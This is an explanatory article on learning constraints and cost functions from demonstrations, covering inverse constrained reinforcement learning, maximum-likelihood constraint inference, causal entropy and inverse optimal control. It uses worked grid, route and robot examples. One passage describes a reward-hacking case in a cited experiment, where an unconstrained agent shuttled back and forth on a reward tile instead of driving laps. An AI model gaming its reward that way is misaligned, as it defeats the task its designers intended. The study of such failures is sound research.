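# Learning constraints and cost functions from demonstrations and human feedback

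## What does it mean to learn a constraint?

Constraint inference means estimating limits on behavior from evidence about what people do, permit or stop. Researchers in machine learning and control theory use it to design agents, such as robots, driving software, simulated characters and language models, that must pursue a goal without causing harm. Often nobody can write the limits down as a formula, so the agent has to learn them from recordings of people doing the task safely, recordings of failures, people's judgments of particular actions, or the moments when a person took over the controls.

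*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2024) introduces the problem with the example of merging onto a highway. A short gap between cars is enough in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but the same gap is dangerous in fast traffic on an open road in bad weather. A fixed minimum of, say, thirty metres would leave a car stranded on the ramp during a traffic jam and could still be too short at speed on ice. Adding terms for speed, traffic density and road surface would require someone to choose every coefficient. Most people who merge well every day could not supply those numbers, but they can supply a record of the gaps they took and the gaps they let pass.

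### The constrained decision problem

To learn a limit from such a record, we need a description of the task that still makes sense without the limit. The standard choice is a Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the agent is in a state $s$ (the positions and speeds of the cars), takes an action $a$ (accelerate, brake, change lane) and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, a number that is higher when the step serves the task better. The next state depends only on the current state and action, and may be partly random. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions that results from following a policy. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$.

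A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds two things: a cost function $c(s,a)$, which sets the harm charged for action $a$ in state $s$, and a budget $\varepsilon$, the largest expected total cost that the agent may incur. Control theorists also use "cost" for whatever a planner minimizes, such as fuel or path length; here the word means harm. The agent's problem is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \varepsilon .$$

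The expectation averages over chance in the environment and in the policy. A task may have several cost functions, each with its own budget.

The budget $\varepsilon$ determines whether a constraint is hard or soft. If costs are never negative and $\varepsilon$ is zero, the constraint is hard. The average cost can then be zero only if every cost is zero (outside cases of probability zero), so the policy may never take a costly step. If $\varepsilon$ is above zero, the constraint is soft, and the policy may take occasional costly steps as long as the average cost stays within the budget. For example, suppose a crash has a cost of 10 and a policy crashes in one run out of a hundred. Without discounting, the expected cost is 0.1, so the policy is allowed under a budget of 0.1 but not under a budget of 0.

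Much of the research concerns hard constraints. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) consider only a budget of zero, because safety rules and physical laws are often hard constraints. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) express the same requirement as a constraint function that must stay at or below zero at every time step with probability one. A hard constraint suits the highway merge less well, because careful drivers accept some small chance of having to brake hard, and a rule with no tolerance might keep them off the highway.

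The CMDP also has a form without the time index. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends in each state-action pair:

$$\rho^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t P^\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

Over an infinite horizon, the shares add up to one, and the budget condition becomes $\sum_{s,a}\rho^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\varepsilon$. This condition is linear in $\rho^\pi$, which makes the problem easier to analyze. Occupancy measures are also useful for constraint inference because two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected reward and cost, whatever the reward and cost functions are. A learner that matches the occupancy measure of a safe expert therefore stays within the expert's budget in that environment, even if its estimate of the cost function is wrong.

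An algorithm can solve a CMDP by maximizing $r(s,a) - \lambda c(s,a)$, where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how heavily the cost is penalized. During training, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the policy exceeds its cost budget and lowers it while the policy is under budget, which brings the penalty to roughly the size needed to enforce the constraint.

### Seeking the limit instead of the reward

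Researchers inferred objectives from behavior long before they inferred constraints. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) took an optimal policy and the constraints as given and looked for the criterion that would lead to that policy. In 1964, Kalman posed his inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find the functions that a given control law optimizes for a given system. Ng and Russell posed the question for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

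Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates the reward that a demonstrator appears to maximize. The learner observes trajectories, assumes that they are optimal or nearly so, and searches for a reward function under which they would be. Many reward functions fit the same trajectories. A reward of zero everywhere, for instance, makes every policy optimal, so every IRL method needs some extra principle for choosing among the rewards that fit. Arora and Doshi (2021) and the survey by Liu and colleagues both use a freeway merge as an example. In Arora and Doshi's IRL version, the learner uses recorded trajectories to estimate a typical driver's preferences about safety and speed. In the constraint version from Liu and colleagues, the learner is given that drivers want to get onto the highway quickly, and it infers the smallest gap they will accept.

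Constraint inference usually treats the reward as known and infers the constraints. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) assume that the learner observes rewards but not costs. Anwar and colleagues defend treating the reward as known by pointing out that most tasks have the form "do this" while not doing certain other things, and that the "do this" part is often easy to write as a simple reward. The assumption also removes a lot of ambiguity, because if both the reward and the constraints were unknown, a detour could reflect either a preference or a prohibition.

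A Lagrange multiplier can turn a constraint into a penalty, but a penalty learned under one set of rewards may not enforce the constraint when the rewards change. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two routes. The direct route passes through a certain state and earns 10, while the detour avoids that state and earns 9. The expert always takes the detour. A learner can reproduce this choice by forbidding the state or by subtracting, say, 1.5 for entering it, which reduces the direct route's reward to 8.5. If the detour's reward then drops to 8, an agent with the constraint still takes the detour, because the state is forbidden whatever the reward, but an agent with the penalty takes the direct route, because 8.5 is more than 8.

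In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) also argued for treating constraint learning as a separate subject, partly because a car must avoid collisions and a penalty on collisions is a poor substitute for that requirement. Earlier work in robotics had learned constraints with particular geometric shapes, or constraints within a single task. Chou and colleagues presented learning one constraint shared by many tasks as a new problem. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied constraint inference for Markov decision processes, and two years later Anwar and colleagues stated the problem under the name inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL). By October 2026, Zhang and colleagues had sorted most of the field into two lines of work, inverse optimal control and ICRL. Inverse optimal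 control uses the mathematical conditions that an optimal trajectory must satisfy, typically with known equations of motion. ICRL can work without those equations but usually needs a lot of trial and error.

### The ICRL loop on a small grid

Both lines of work start from a nominal model, the learner's model of the environment and reward before it adds any inferred constraint. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a generic car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road may have a legal limit of 100 km/h and an engine that manages only 4 m/s². The nominal model lacks both limits, and it doesn't matter for inference that one is legal and the other physical. A constraint in this setting is a set of state-action pairs that are ruled out.

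ICRL alternates between planning and constraint inference. In a grid with three rows and five columns, an agent starts in the bottom left corner and its goal is in the bottom right corner. It loses one point of reward per step, so the shortest path earns the most. The expert instead goes up two cells to the top row, crosses there, and comes down on the far side, which takes eight steps when the direct route takes four.

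In round one the learner plans without constraints and finds the four-step path along the bottom row. The expert didn't take this shorter path and never entered its three middle cells, so the learner forbids them. In round two the best remaining path goes up one cell and crosses along the second row, in six steps. The expert avoided that path too, so the learner forbids the three middle cells of the second row. In round three the learner finds the eight-step path along the top, which matches the expert's, so the loop stops.

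The learner has reproduced the expert's behavior, but it has also forbidden every cell she did not enter. A wall of two cells, in the bottom and second rows of the middle column, would also have made her eight steps a shortest path. Liu and colleagues call forbidding every unvisited cell a trivial solution, and practical methods add a preference for small constraint sets to avoid it. The preference is reasonable, but it comes from the designer and not from the expert's behavior.

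Forbidding cells one at a time doesn't work for a robot with continuous joint angles, so Anwar and colleagues train a neural network that gives each state-action pair a number between 0 and 1, close to 1 where the pair seems permissible. The cost is one minus that number. Each round first trains a policy under the current cost, using a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the constraint. It then raises the network's output on pairs in the expert's trajectories and lowers it on pairs in the policy's. This update rule comes from a likelihood model in which trajectories with more reward are exponentially more probable. The two adjustments cancel on pairs that the expert and the policy visit equally often, which is the continuous counterpart of two paths agreeing on the grid. An extra term pulls the network's outputs toward 1 to keep the constraint small.

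In this algorithm, a constraint that is hard by definition becomes slightly soft in the computation. The network's output never quite reaches 1, so every step carries some tiny cost, and no policy would satisfy a budget of exactly zero. Anwar and colleagues therefore train with a very small positive budget. The loop also takes a lot of computation, because planning means solving a reinforcement learning problem. The policy may well break the true constraint while it is still learning, which does little harm in a simulator but is a serious objection to training on a real machine.

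### Four kinds of evidence

The expert on the grid gave a safe demonstration, which is the most studied kind of evidence. By itself, it shows that the nine cells on her path are permitted, provided she followed the rule. Inferring that any cell is forbidden also requires the reward. The route along the bottom row is four steps shorter, so an expert who wanted a short path would have taken it if she were allowed to. If she was careless or had a purpose that the reward omits, the nine cells are still permitted, but her demonstration no longer supports the inference that others are forbidden.

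An unsafe demonstration, such as a recorded crash, is direct evidence that a prohibition exists, but it does not locate it. Chou and colleagues express the logic of both cases in a form that a computer can solve. Let $O(z)$ be 1 if cell $z$ is forbidden and 0 if it is not. Then

$$\sum_{z \in \text{safe path}} O(z) = 0, \qquad \sum_{z \in \text{unsafe path}} O(z) \ge 1 .$$

A path is unsafe if it contains at least one forbidden cell, and safe otherwise. In their method, the unsafe paths come from a sampler rather than from recorded failures. The sampler looks for trajectories that do better than the expert's while obeying every known constraint. Combining safe and unsafe paths narrows down which cells are forbidden. If a path along the bottom row of the grid is unsafe, any of its five cells could be forbidden, but the expert's safe path shows that the start and the goal are allowed, which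 leaves three candidates.

A label is one person's judgment of a piece of behavior they are shown, such as that a state is dangerous, a clip is fine, or a reply would do harm. Using labels doesn't require assuming that anyone was pursuing a reward efficiently, or finding a person who can perform the task. A label on a single state identifies where the problem is, whereas an "unsafe" label on a whole trajectory, like a crash, leaves the unsafe step to be found. Whole trajectories are much less work to label, however, and Chou and colleagues count it as an advantage of their method that it needs no finer labels. In either case, the labels cover only what people looked at, and a cost model, a network trained to predict their judgments, has to fill in the rest.

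An intervention is a human stopping, correcting or taking over from an agent while it acts. Part of the appeal of interventions, as Liu and colleagues remark, is that demonstrations are available only where people can operate the system themselves. An intervention shows that the person would not let the agent continue at that moment. She may have objected to the current state or to one she expected a few seconds later, and the learner has to work out which. Periods without intervention are harder to interpret, because she may have approved of what the agent was doing or may not have been watching.

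## How do safe demonstrations reveal what was avoided?

A safe demonstration suggests a prohibition when the demonstrator passed up a better option. One driver who takes the long way round may have missed a turn, but if forty drivers take it, the short road is probably closed. Chou and colleagues' method narrows down which cells might be forbidden, but Scobee and Sastry pointed out that it has no principled way to rank the cells that remain. They proposed ranking candidate constraints by how probable each would make the demonstrations, which requires a model of how people choose when nothing is forbidden.

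### From rewards to probabilities

Scobee and Sastry borrowed the model that Brian Ziebart and colleagues had proposed for IRL in 2008. A feasible trajectory $\tau$ with total reward $R(\tau)$ has probability

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\text{feasible } \tau'} e^{R(\tau')},$$

and an infeasible trajectory has probability zero. The sum $Z$, called the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. One extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely, so demonstrators mostly choose good routes and sometimes choose worse ones. A multiplier $\beta$ on the reward can make them stricter or sloppier, and Scobee and Sastry fold it into the reward itself.

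The exponential comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy (roughly, the most spread out) among those that fit the data. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) mentions one justification, which is that this distribution minimizes the expected log loss if an adversary picks the true distribution from those that fit. This is a reason to model cautiously, but not evidence that people's choices really follow an exponential distribution.

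Now suppose the learner adds a constraint $C$ to the nominal model. Some trajectories become infeasible, their terms drop out of the sum, and $Z$ shrinks to $Z(C)$. For $N$ independent demonstrations $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N$ that all obey $C$, the likelihood is

$$P(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{i=1}^N e^{R(\tau_i)} .$$

If even one demonstration breaks $C$, the likelihood is zero, which is worse than having no constraints at all (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2021, *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*).

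The product on the right doesn't depend on $C$, so the learner can raise the likelihood only by making $Z(C)$ smaller. If $C$ removes trajectories that together had probability $m$, then $Z(C) = (1-m)Z$, and the likelihood rises by a factor of $(1-m)^{-N}$. If all constraints are equally probable a priori, the most probable constraint given the demonstrations is therefore the one that removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration.

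The quantity $(1-m)^N$ is the probability that $N$ people who were free to do what $C$ forbids would all happen not to do it. The smaller this probability, the stronger the case for $C$.

### Three routes and ten travelers

Suppose three routes lead to the same place, with a reward of −2 for route A, −3 for B and −4 for C. Ten travelers all take B.

| Forbidden | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Chance that all ten take B |
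|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.0000008 |
| A | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.044 |
| A and C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The ten trips are about 57,000 times as likely if A is forbidden than if it is open. If the travelers were free to use A, the best route, all ten would avoid it only about once in 57,000 tries. Unless the reward is wrong, A is almost certainly closed.

Forbidding C as well multiplies the likelihood by another 23 and raises the probability of the ten trips to 1. The evidence for this constraint is much weaker, though, because C was already the worst route. With A closed, ten travelers free to use C would all avoid it 4% of the time. A learner that checks dozens of candidate constraints will see coincidences this unlikely fairly often.

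Maximum likelihood alone is not enough to learn C if the learner may forbid any set of state-action pairs. Removing any trajectory that nobody demonstrated makes $Z$ smaller and the demonstrations more likely, so the learner does best by forbidding every pair it has not seen. This is the trivial solution from the grid in the previous section.

### Growing the constraint set one piece at a time

Scobee and Sastry considered three ways to prevent this. A designer who knows the system can restrict the search to a library of plausible constraints. The learner can penalize larger constraint sets, but then it has to compare every combination, and a grid of 81 cells has about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ sets of forbidden cells. They chose the third way, which is to add one small constraint at a time and stop early. Each candidate forbids a single state, a single action, or a single feature, meaning a property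 that several state-action pairs share, such as crossing a patch of grass.

The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Compute how demonstrators would behave under the constraints found so far.
2. For each candidate, compute the share of trajectories that would touch it at least once.
3. Discard every candidate that a demonstration touches, and pick the one with the largest share among the rest.
4. If the pick improves the fit by more than a threshold, add it and start again. Otherwise stop.

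Ziebart's algorithm computes the expected number of visits, so Scobee and Sastry changed it to match the "at least once" in step 2. A trajectory that crosses a cell three times still disappears only once when that cell is forbidden, so their version counts it once.

Picking a fixed number of sets that together cover the most weight is a classic problem called maximum coverage. It is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast exact method, but the greedy approach has a guarantee. After $i$ rounds,

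$$\text{probability removed by the greedy set} \;\ge\; \Big[1 - \Big(\tfrac{i-1}{i}\Big)^i\Big] \times \text{probability removed by the best } i \text{ constraints}.$$

The factor is 1 after one round, 0.75 after two and about 0.70 after three, and it never falls below 0.63. The guarantee covers only how much probability the constraints remove, so a false constraint that blocks a popular path counts as much as a true one.

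Step 4 needs a measure of fit. Scobee and Sastry decided against the likelihood of the whole data set, because it depends on how many demonstrations there are even if each one is equally probable. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model's distribution to the observed one,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_\tau P_{\text{observed}}(\tau)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{observed}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{model}}(\tau)},$$

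which is zero when the two agree. A new constraint has to lower this number by more than a threshold $d$.

For the ten travelers, the divergence starts at 1.408. Forbidding A lowers it by 1.094, and forbidding C then lowers it by the remaining 0.313. With $d = 0.5$ the algorithm forbids only A, but with $d = 0.1$, the value Scobee and Sastry chose for their tests, it also forbids C. The travelers' behavior is the same in both cases, so whether the algorithm forbids C depends on the designer's choice of $d$.

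The threshold is easier to judge as a probability. Removing a share $m$ of the current probability lowers the divergence by $-\log(1-m)$, so $d = 0.1$ means accepting any undemonstrated candidate that removes more than about 9.5%. C starts with a share of only 9.0% and would fail, but after A is removed its share rises to 26.9% and it passes. Removing the best route raises the probability of every remaining route, so if nobody uses one of them, that is stronger evidence that it is constrained too.

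This rule does not depend on the sample size $N$. If a single traveler had taken B, forbidding C would still lower the divergence by 0.313, and the algorithm with $d = 0.1$ would still forbid it, although one traveler free to use C would avoid it 73% of the time. More demonstrations help only indirectly. If C is open, someone will eventually take it, and step 3 will then permanently remove it from the list. Among a hundred travelers, this is practically certain.

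### A simulated grid and sixteen volunteers

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid where simulated agents moved from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, by straight or diagonal steps, and earned more for shorter paths. The true model included constraints on certain states, actions and features. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm selected feature, action and state constraints in turn, and all of them were true. It missed others, such as the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the bottom right corner would hardly ever make that move anyway, so its absence from the demonstrations was almost no evidence that it was forbidden.

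They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over ten fresh samples for each setting. The false positive rate, the proportion of selected constraints that were not real, rose when they lowered the threshold and fell when they added demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could match the observed trajectories closely and still have a high false positive rate. This is the same overfitting as in the three-route example, so a good fit to the demonstrations is weak evidence that the constraints are right.

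For the second test, 16 volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor, and Scobee and Sastry mapped their paths onto a grid of one-foot cells. They had learned the reward by applying maximum entropy IRL to recordings of people walking across the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm found an obstacle in the middle of the room. It left some of the obstacle's cells unmarked, because the marked ones already made those cells unlikely to be visited, and it wrongly marked three free cells. A lower threshold might have filled in the missing cells, but it could also have marked more free cells.

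This evidence from real people is encouraging, but the conditions were favorable. Few applications have a recording of the same task from before the constraint existed. Every demonstration also has to obey the constraint, because the method would rule out a cell at the edge of the obstacle if even one person stepped on it. A later section covers demonstrators who break the rule.

### A network in place of the list

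Besides being limited to discrete states, the greedy algorithm needs the transition probabilities, which often nobody knows. Anwar and colleagues kept Scobee and Sastry's likelihood and replaced the list of constraints with the neural network from the previous section. Its output is $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, near 1 for permissible pairs, and $\theta$ stands for its weights. The feasibility of a whole trajectory is the product over its steps, $\zeta_\theta(\tau) = \prod_t \zeta_\theta(s_t,a_t)$, so a single forbidden step is enough to rule it out. The log-likelihood per demonstration becomes

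$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \big[R(\tau_i) + \log \zeta_\theta(\tau_i)\big] - \log \int e^{R(\tau)}\,\zeta_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

The integral is the partition function again, with trajectories fading out gradually where they used to disappear. Write $g(\tau)$ for the gradient of $\log \zeta_\theta(\tau)$ with respect to the weights. Differentiating the log-likelihood then gives

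$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \big(\text{mean of } g \text{ over the demonstrations}\big) - \big(\text{mean of } g \text{ over trajectories from } \pi_\theta\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that the current constraint induces. The learner can estimate the second term by running that policy in a simulator, so it needs no formula for the transitions.

Suppose the network starts with the same output, close to 1, for each of the three routes. The demonstrations contain B every time and the unconstrained policy takes it 24.5% of the time, so the gradient with respect to $\log\zeta$ is +0.755 for B. It is −0.665 for A and −0.090 for C. Training therefore lowers the output for A quickly and the output for C slowly. Once A's output is near zero, the gradient for C strengthens from −0.090 to −0.269. The likelihood has no term to stop this decline, so the network would also end up forbidding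 every route that nobody took.

A regularizer is meant to prevent this. Anwar and colleagues add

$$-\,\delta \sum_{\tau} \big|1 - \zeta_\theta(\tau)\big|$$

to the objective, summed over the expert's trajectories and the policy's, which charges the network for every trajectory it marks as infeasible. The weight $\delta$, which they set to 0.5 or 0.6, does the job that the KL threshold did on the grid, and the demonstrations do not determine it either. Liu and colleagues print this term with a plus sign in their survey. With that sign it would reward the network for forbidding more, so anyone implementing the method should follow the original.

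Training a new policy after every update of the network would be very slow. Anwar and colleagues instead reuse trajectories from an older policy and correct for the mismatch with importance sampling, which weights each old sample by how much more or less probable it has become. Under the exponential model the rewards cancel out of this ratio, leaving

$$\omega(s,a) = \frac{\zeta_\theta(s,a)}{\zeta_{\bar\theta}(s,a)},$$

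where $\bar\theta$ are the weights from when the old policy was trained. If the network used to give a step 0.8 and now gives it 0.2, the step counts for a quarter of its former weight. The derivation assumes that the partition function has barely changed in the meantime. Anwar and colleagues therefore bound the KL divergence between the old and new policies, and when the bound passes a limit they stop updating the network and train a fresh policy. In their tests on a simulated running robot, both the weights and the early stopping turned out to be important.

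Another of their tests concerned reward hacking, where an agent collects reward in a way its designer did not intend. An agent on a rectangular track earned 3 points whenever it moved onto a marked tile. It was supposed to drive laps, but without constraints it stepped back and forth on one tile and earned more than the expert. From a single demonstration of 200 steps, the method learned a constraint that made the agent drive laps. In two further tests, simulated robots with two and four legs could run backwards more easily than forwards, and the true constraint forbade the area behind a line. The learned policies also matched the expert's performance in these tests, from 10 and 45 demonstrations respectively.

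An adapted imitation method did as well as the likelihood approach on all three tasks. It trained a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the policy's and used the output in the reward, with no likelihood model of constraints. Matching the expert on the original task is therefore weak evidence for the likelihood approach in particular. The two methods differed only when Anwar and colleagues applied the learned constraints to robots with other bodies or rewards. Under the imitation method's constraints, the robots broke no rules but also failed at their tasks, probably because the method had forbidden too much.

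The theory and the experiments also don't quite match. The derivation requires a policy that chooses according to the exponential model, and Anwar and colleagues prove that adding an entropy term to the policy's objective produces one. But their listed settings give that term a weight of zero in every experiment. The policies were therefore trained only to maximize reward under the constraint, and the gradient used to update the network only approximated the one they derived.

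### When chance has a say

Both methods assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The exponential model goes wrong without that assumption, because it assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, including the parts the demonstrator doesn't control.

A driver can take a side street, with a reward of −3, or a main road, with a reward of −1 if it is clear and −6 if it is jammed. The main road is clear half the time, and she has to choose before she knows about the traffic. Its average reward is −3.5, so she should slightly prefer the side street. But a model that weights each of the three possible trips by the chance of its traffic times the exponential of its reward gives the main road 79% of the probability. The model treats the driver as if she could choose the traffic along with the road, so the road is clear on 99% of its main-road trips, rather than half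 of them.

In constraint inference, this mistake leads the learner to treat caution as evidence of a prohibition. Three drivers may all take the side street just because they dislike the risk of the main road. But the model gives this outcome a 1% chance when the main road is open, so the learner has good reason to infer that the road is closed.

Gleave and Toyer explain the problem by splitting a trajectory's entropy into the randomness of the transitions and the causal entropy, which is the randomness of the demonstrator's actions given what she knows when she acts. Maximizing the sum of the two favors policies that visit states with more random transitions, even though that randomness is unrelated to how undecided the demonstrator is. They conclude that in stochastic environments one should maximize only the causal entropy.

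McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, rebuilt the method on this basis. The probabilities now come from values that the learner computes backwards from the final time step:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log\!\!\sum_{\text{allowed } a}\!\! e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a|s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)} .$$

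Unlike the trajectory model, this model averages over chance outcomes before taking the exponential. For the driver, the main road has $Q = -3.5$ and the side street has $Q = -3$, so she takes the side street 62% of the time. Three drivers in a row would all take it 24% of the time, so seeing this happen is only weak evidence of a constraint. The quantity $e^{V}$ at the starting state replaces $Z$, and the greedy algorithm again looks for the constraint that reduces it most without excluding a demonstration.

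Randomness also makes strict prohibitions impractical. On a slippery grid, any move next to a forbidden cell might end in it, so a hard constraint on that cell would forbid every move nearby. McPherson and colleagues instead use a chance constraint, which limits the probability of entering a dangerous state $x$ in one step to $\psi(x)$. A value of 0 is a hard constraint, and a value of 1 is no constraint. The learner sets $\psi(x)$ to the lowest value that permits every risk the demonstrators took and leaves each neighboring state at least one permitted action. In principle, demonstrations therefore reveal how much risk people accept as well as what they avoid.

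The test used 100 simulated demonstrations on a grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in a wrong direction. The first five constraints the algorithm picked were true, though the gain in likelihood fell off after the fourth. The sixth was false and sat on the edge of the area the demonstrations covered. The algorithm missed the true constraints outside that area. All the constraints, true and candidate, had a fixed risk tolerance $\psi$ of 0.25, so the test does not show whether the method can recover an unknown tolerance.

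The running time of this algorithm grows with the cube of the number of states, which again limits it to small grids. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extended causal entropy to continuous states and actions by giving up the constraint set altogether. They write the cost as

$$c(s,a) = \lambda \cdot \phi(s,a), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

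where $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of nonnegative features and $\lambda$ holds one Lagrange multiplier for each. The learner alternates between training a policy under this cost, with a bonus for causal entropy, and adjusting $\lambda$. If the policy accumulates more of a feature than the expert does, that feature's multiplier goes up, and if it accumulates less, the multiplier goes down, but never below zero. A neural network can supply the features, and the learner then adjusts it along with the multipliers.

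Baert and colleagues compared their method with that of Anwar and colleagues on a grid where, with a set probability, the environment ignored the agent's action and moved it to a random neighboring cell. As that probability rose, Baert's method earned slightly less reward and violated slightly more constraints. Anwar's older method worked while the randomness was small but failed as it increased, as the theory predicts. Baert's method also did better on a highway task built from recorded German traffic, where the other drivers are unpredictable, though no method could avoid violations there because some runs began with the constraint already violated.

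They also report gains on several simulated robots, but those robots have deterministic dynamics, so the two kinds of entropy coincide and something else must explain the gains. One likely explanation is that they pretrained the feature network to compress and reconstruct trajectories. For a simulated swimmer, skipping this pretraining cut the reward from 257 to 165 and raised the share of time steps with a violation from 0.2% to 22%. Even with pretraining, the learned policies often fell short of the expert.

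### What later methods kept and replaced

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm is the first of 18 listed in the survey by Liu and colleagues. Most of the later ones also assume a known reward and a noisy demonstrator who prefers better trajectories, and they still favor small constraints. McPherson and colleagues kept the greedy search, as did a 2023 method for optimal control, but most methods for continuous problems train a network, as Anwar and colleagues did. For random dynamics, causal entropy has largely replaced trajectory entropy. Several later methods let the demonstrator incur some cost, up to a positive budget, and others estimate a distribution over constraints rather than the single best set that Scobee and Sastry produced.

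Anwar and colleagues' gradient pushes the network to classify every step the policy takes as infeasible, including safe steps that the expert also takes. Liu and colleagues explain that these conflicting updates slow training and can lead the network to misclassify safe states. Peng and Billard's 2024 method instead treats the policy's steps as unlabeled. It first picks out the reliably infeasible steps, then trains a classifier on those and the expert's steps.

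None of these changes protects the learner from a wrong reward. Suppose route A passes a landfill, so its reward is −5 for the ten travelers but −2 in the learner's model. Even if A were open, there would be a 39% chance that all ten avoided it. The factor of 57,000 that seemed to prove the road closed would then be a result of the learner's mistake about the travelers' reward.

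## How are constraints recovered from demonstrated robot motions?

Many demonstrations that avoid the same region are strong evidence of a constraint, but a roboticist may have only five recorded motions, or one, and has to learn more from each. Inverse optimal control does this by making the stronger assumption that the demonstrated motion was the best one available, or at least that no small change would have improved it. Under this assumption, if the demonstrator could have shortened a robot arm's path by lowering it a centimeter but didn't, something was in the way there.

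### What an optimal motion must satisfy

Let $\xi$ stand for a whole motion, with all its states and controls. The demonstrator minimizes an objective $J(\xi)$, such as path length or effort, which is a reward with the sign reversed. She has to obey the equations of motion, $h(\xi)=0$, and a limit $g(\xi,\theta)\le 0$. The learner knows $J$, $h$ and the general form of $g$, but not the numbers $\theta$, which might be the edges of an obstacle. Apart from some degenerate cases, a locally optimal motion satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for some multipliers $\lambda$ and $\nu$:

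$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Stationarity:}\quad & \nabla J(\xi) + \lambda\,\nabla g(\xi,\theta) + \nu\,\nabla h(\xi) = 0\\
\text{Feasibility:}\quad & g(\xi,\theta)\le 0,\quad h(\xi)=0\\
\text{Nonnegative multipliers:}\quad & \lambda \ge 0\\
\text{Complementary slackness:}\quad & \lambda\, g(\xi,\theta) = 0
\end{aligned}
$$

Stationarity means that the constraint gradients, weighted by their multipliers, exactly cancel the gradient of the demonstrator's cost. Feasibility means that the motion satisfies the constraints. The multiplier $\lambda$ measures how strongly the unknown constraint restricts the motion, and it can't be negative because the constraint only blocks movement into the forbidden region. By complementary slackness, $\lambda$ is zero unless the motion lies exactly on the constraint's boundary. The multiplier $\nu$ measures the same effect for the equations of motion and can have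 either sign.

Suppose a robot on a rail minimizes $(x-3)^2$, its squared distance from a target at position 3, subject to $x\le\theta$, where $\theta$ is the unknown position of a stop. Stationarity gives $2(x-3)+\lambda=0$, so $\lambda=2(3-x)$. If the robot halts at $x=2$, then $\lambda=2$. Because $\lambda$ is positive, the robot must be touching the stop, so $\theta=2$. If it halts at $x=3$, then $\lambda=0$, and the stop could be anywhere from 3 upward. One demonstration that meets an active constraint therefore locates it exactly, but repeated demonstrations that halt at 3 give no more information about $\theta$ than the first.

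If its assumptions are wrong, the learner can infer a stop that doesn't exist. Suppose there is no stop and the robot halts at 2.9 because of friction. The same equations then give $\lambda=0.2$ and a stop at 2.9. Under the exponential model of the previous section, a shortfall this small would be weak evidence of a stop, but here the learner treats it as proof. The learner will also infer a nonexistent stop if it believes the target was 3 when it was 2.

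### Better trajectories that nobody took

The sampler that Chou and colleagues introduced in 2018 doesn't use the KKT conditions, but it needs a demonstration close to the best of all permitted trajectories. Most of the work is finding trajectories that are clearly better than the demonstration and so must be unsafe. A trajectory's positions and controls, listed together, define a point in a high-dimensional space, and the better trajectories that obey the known limits form a region of that space. The sampler starts inside the region, picks a random direction, moves a random distance without leaving the region, and repeats. This technique, called hit-and-run, eventually covers the region evenly.

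When an unsafe trajectory is long, as in the bottom row of the grid, many of its points could be the forbidden ones. Chou and colleagues therefore also keep most of the demonstration fixed and resample a short piece of it. If they move only one point and the result performs better than the demonstration, the moved point must be forbidden, because the demonstrator showed that all the others are safe.

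This way of assigning blame also limits what the method can learn. It can identify a state as certainly forbidden only if the states just before and after it are known to be safe. Chou and colleagues prove that if the robot moves at most $\Delta x$ per step, all certainly forbidden states lie in the obstacle's outer layer of thickness $\Delta x$. Knowing the whole layer would be enough to keep out a robot that takes steps of the same size, but the method often finds only parts of it. For example, where an obstacle has a long straight edge, no shorter path enters it at just one point, so the method cannot identify any state along that edge as certainly forbidden.

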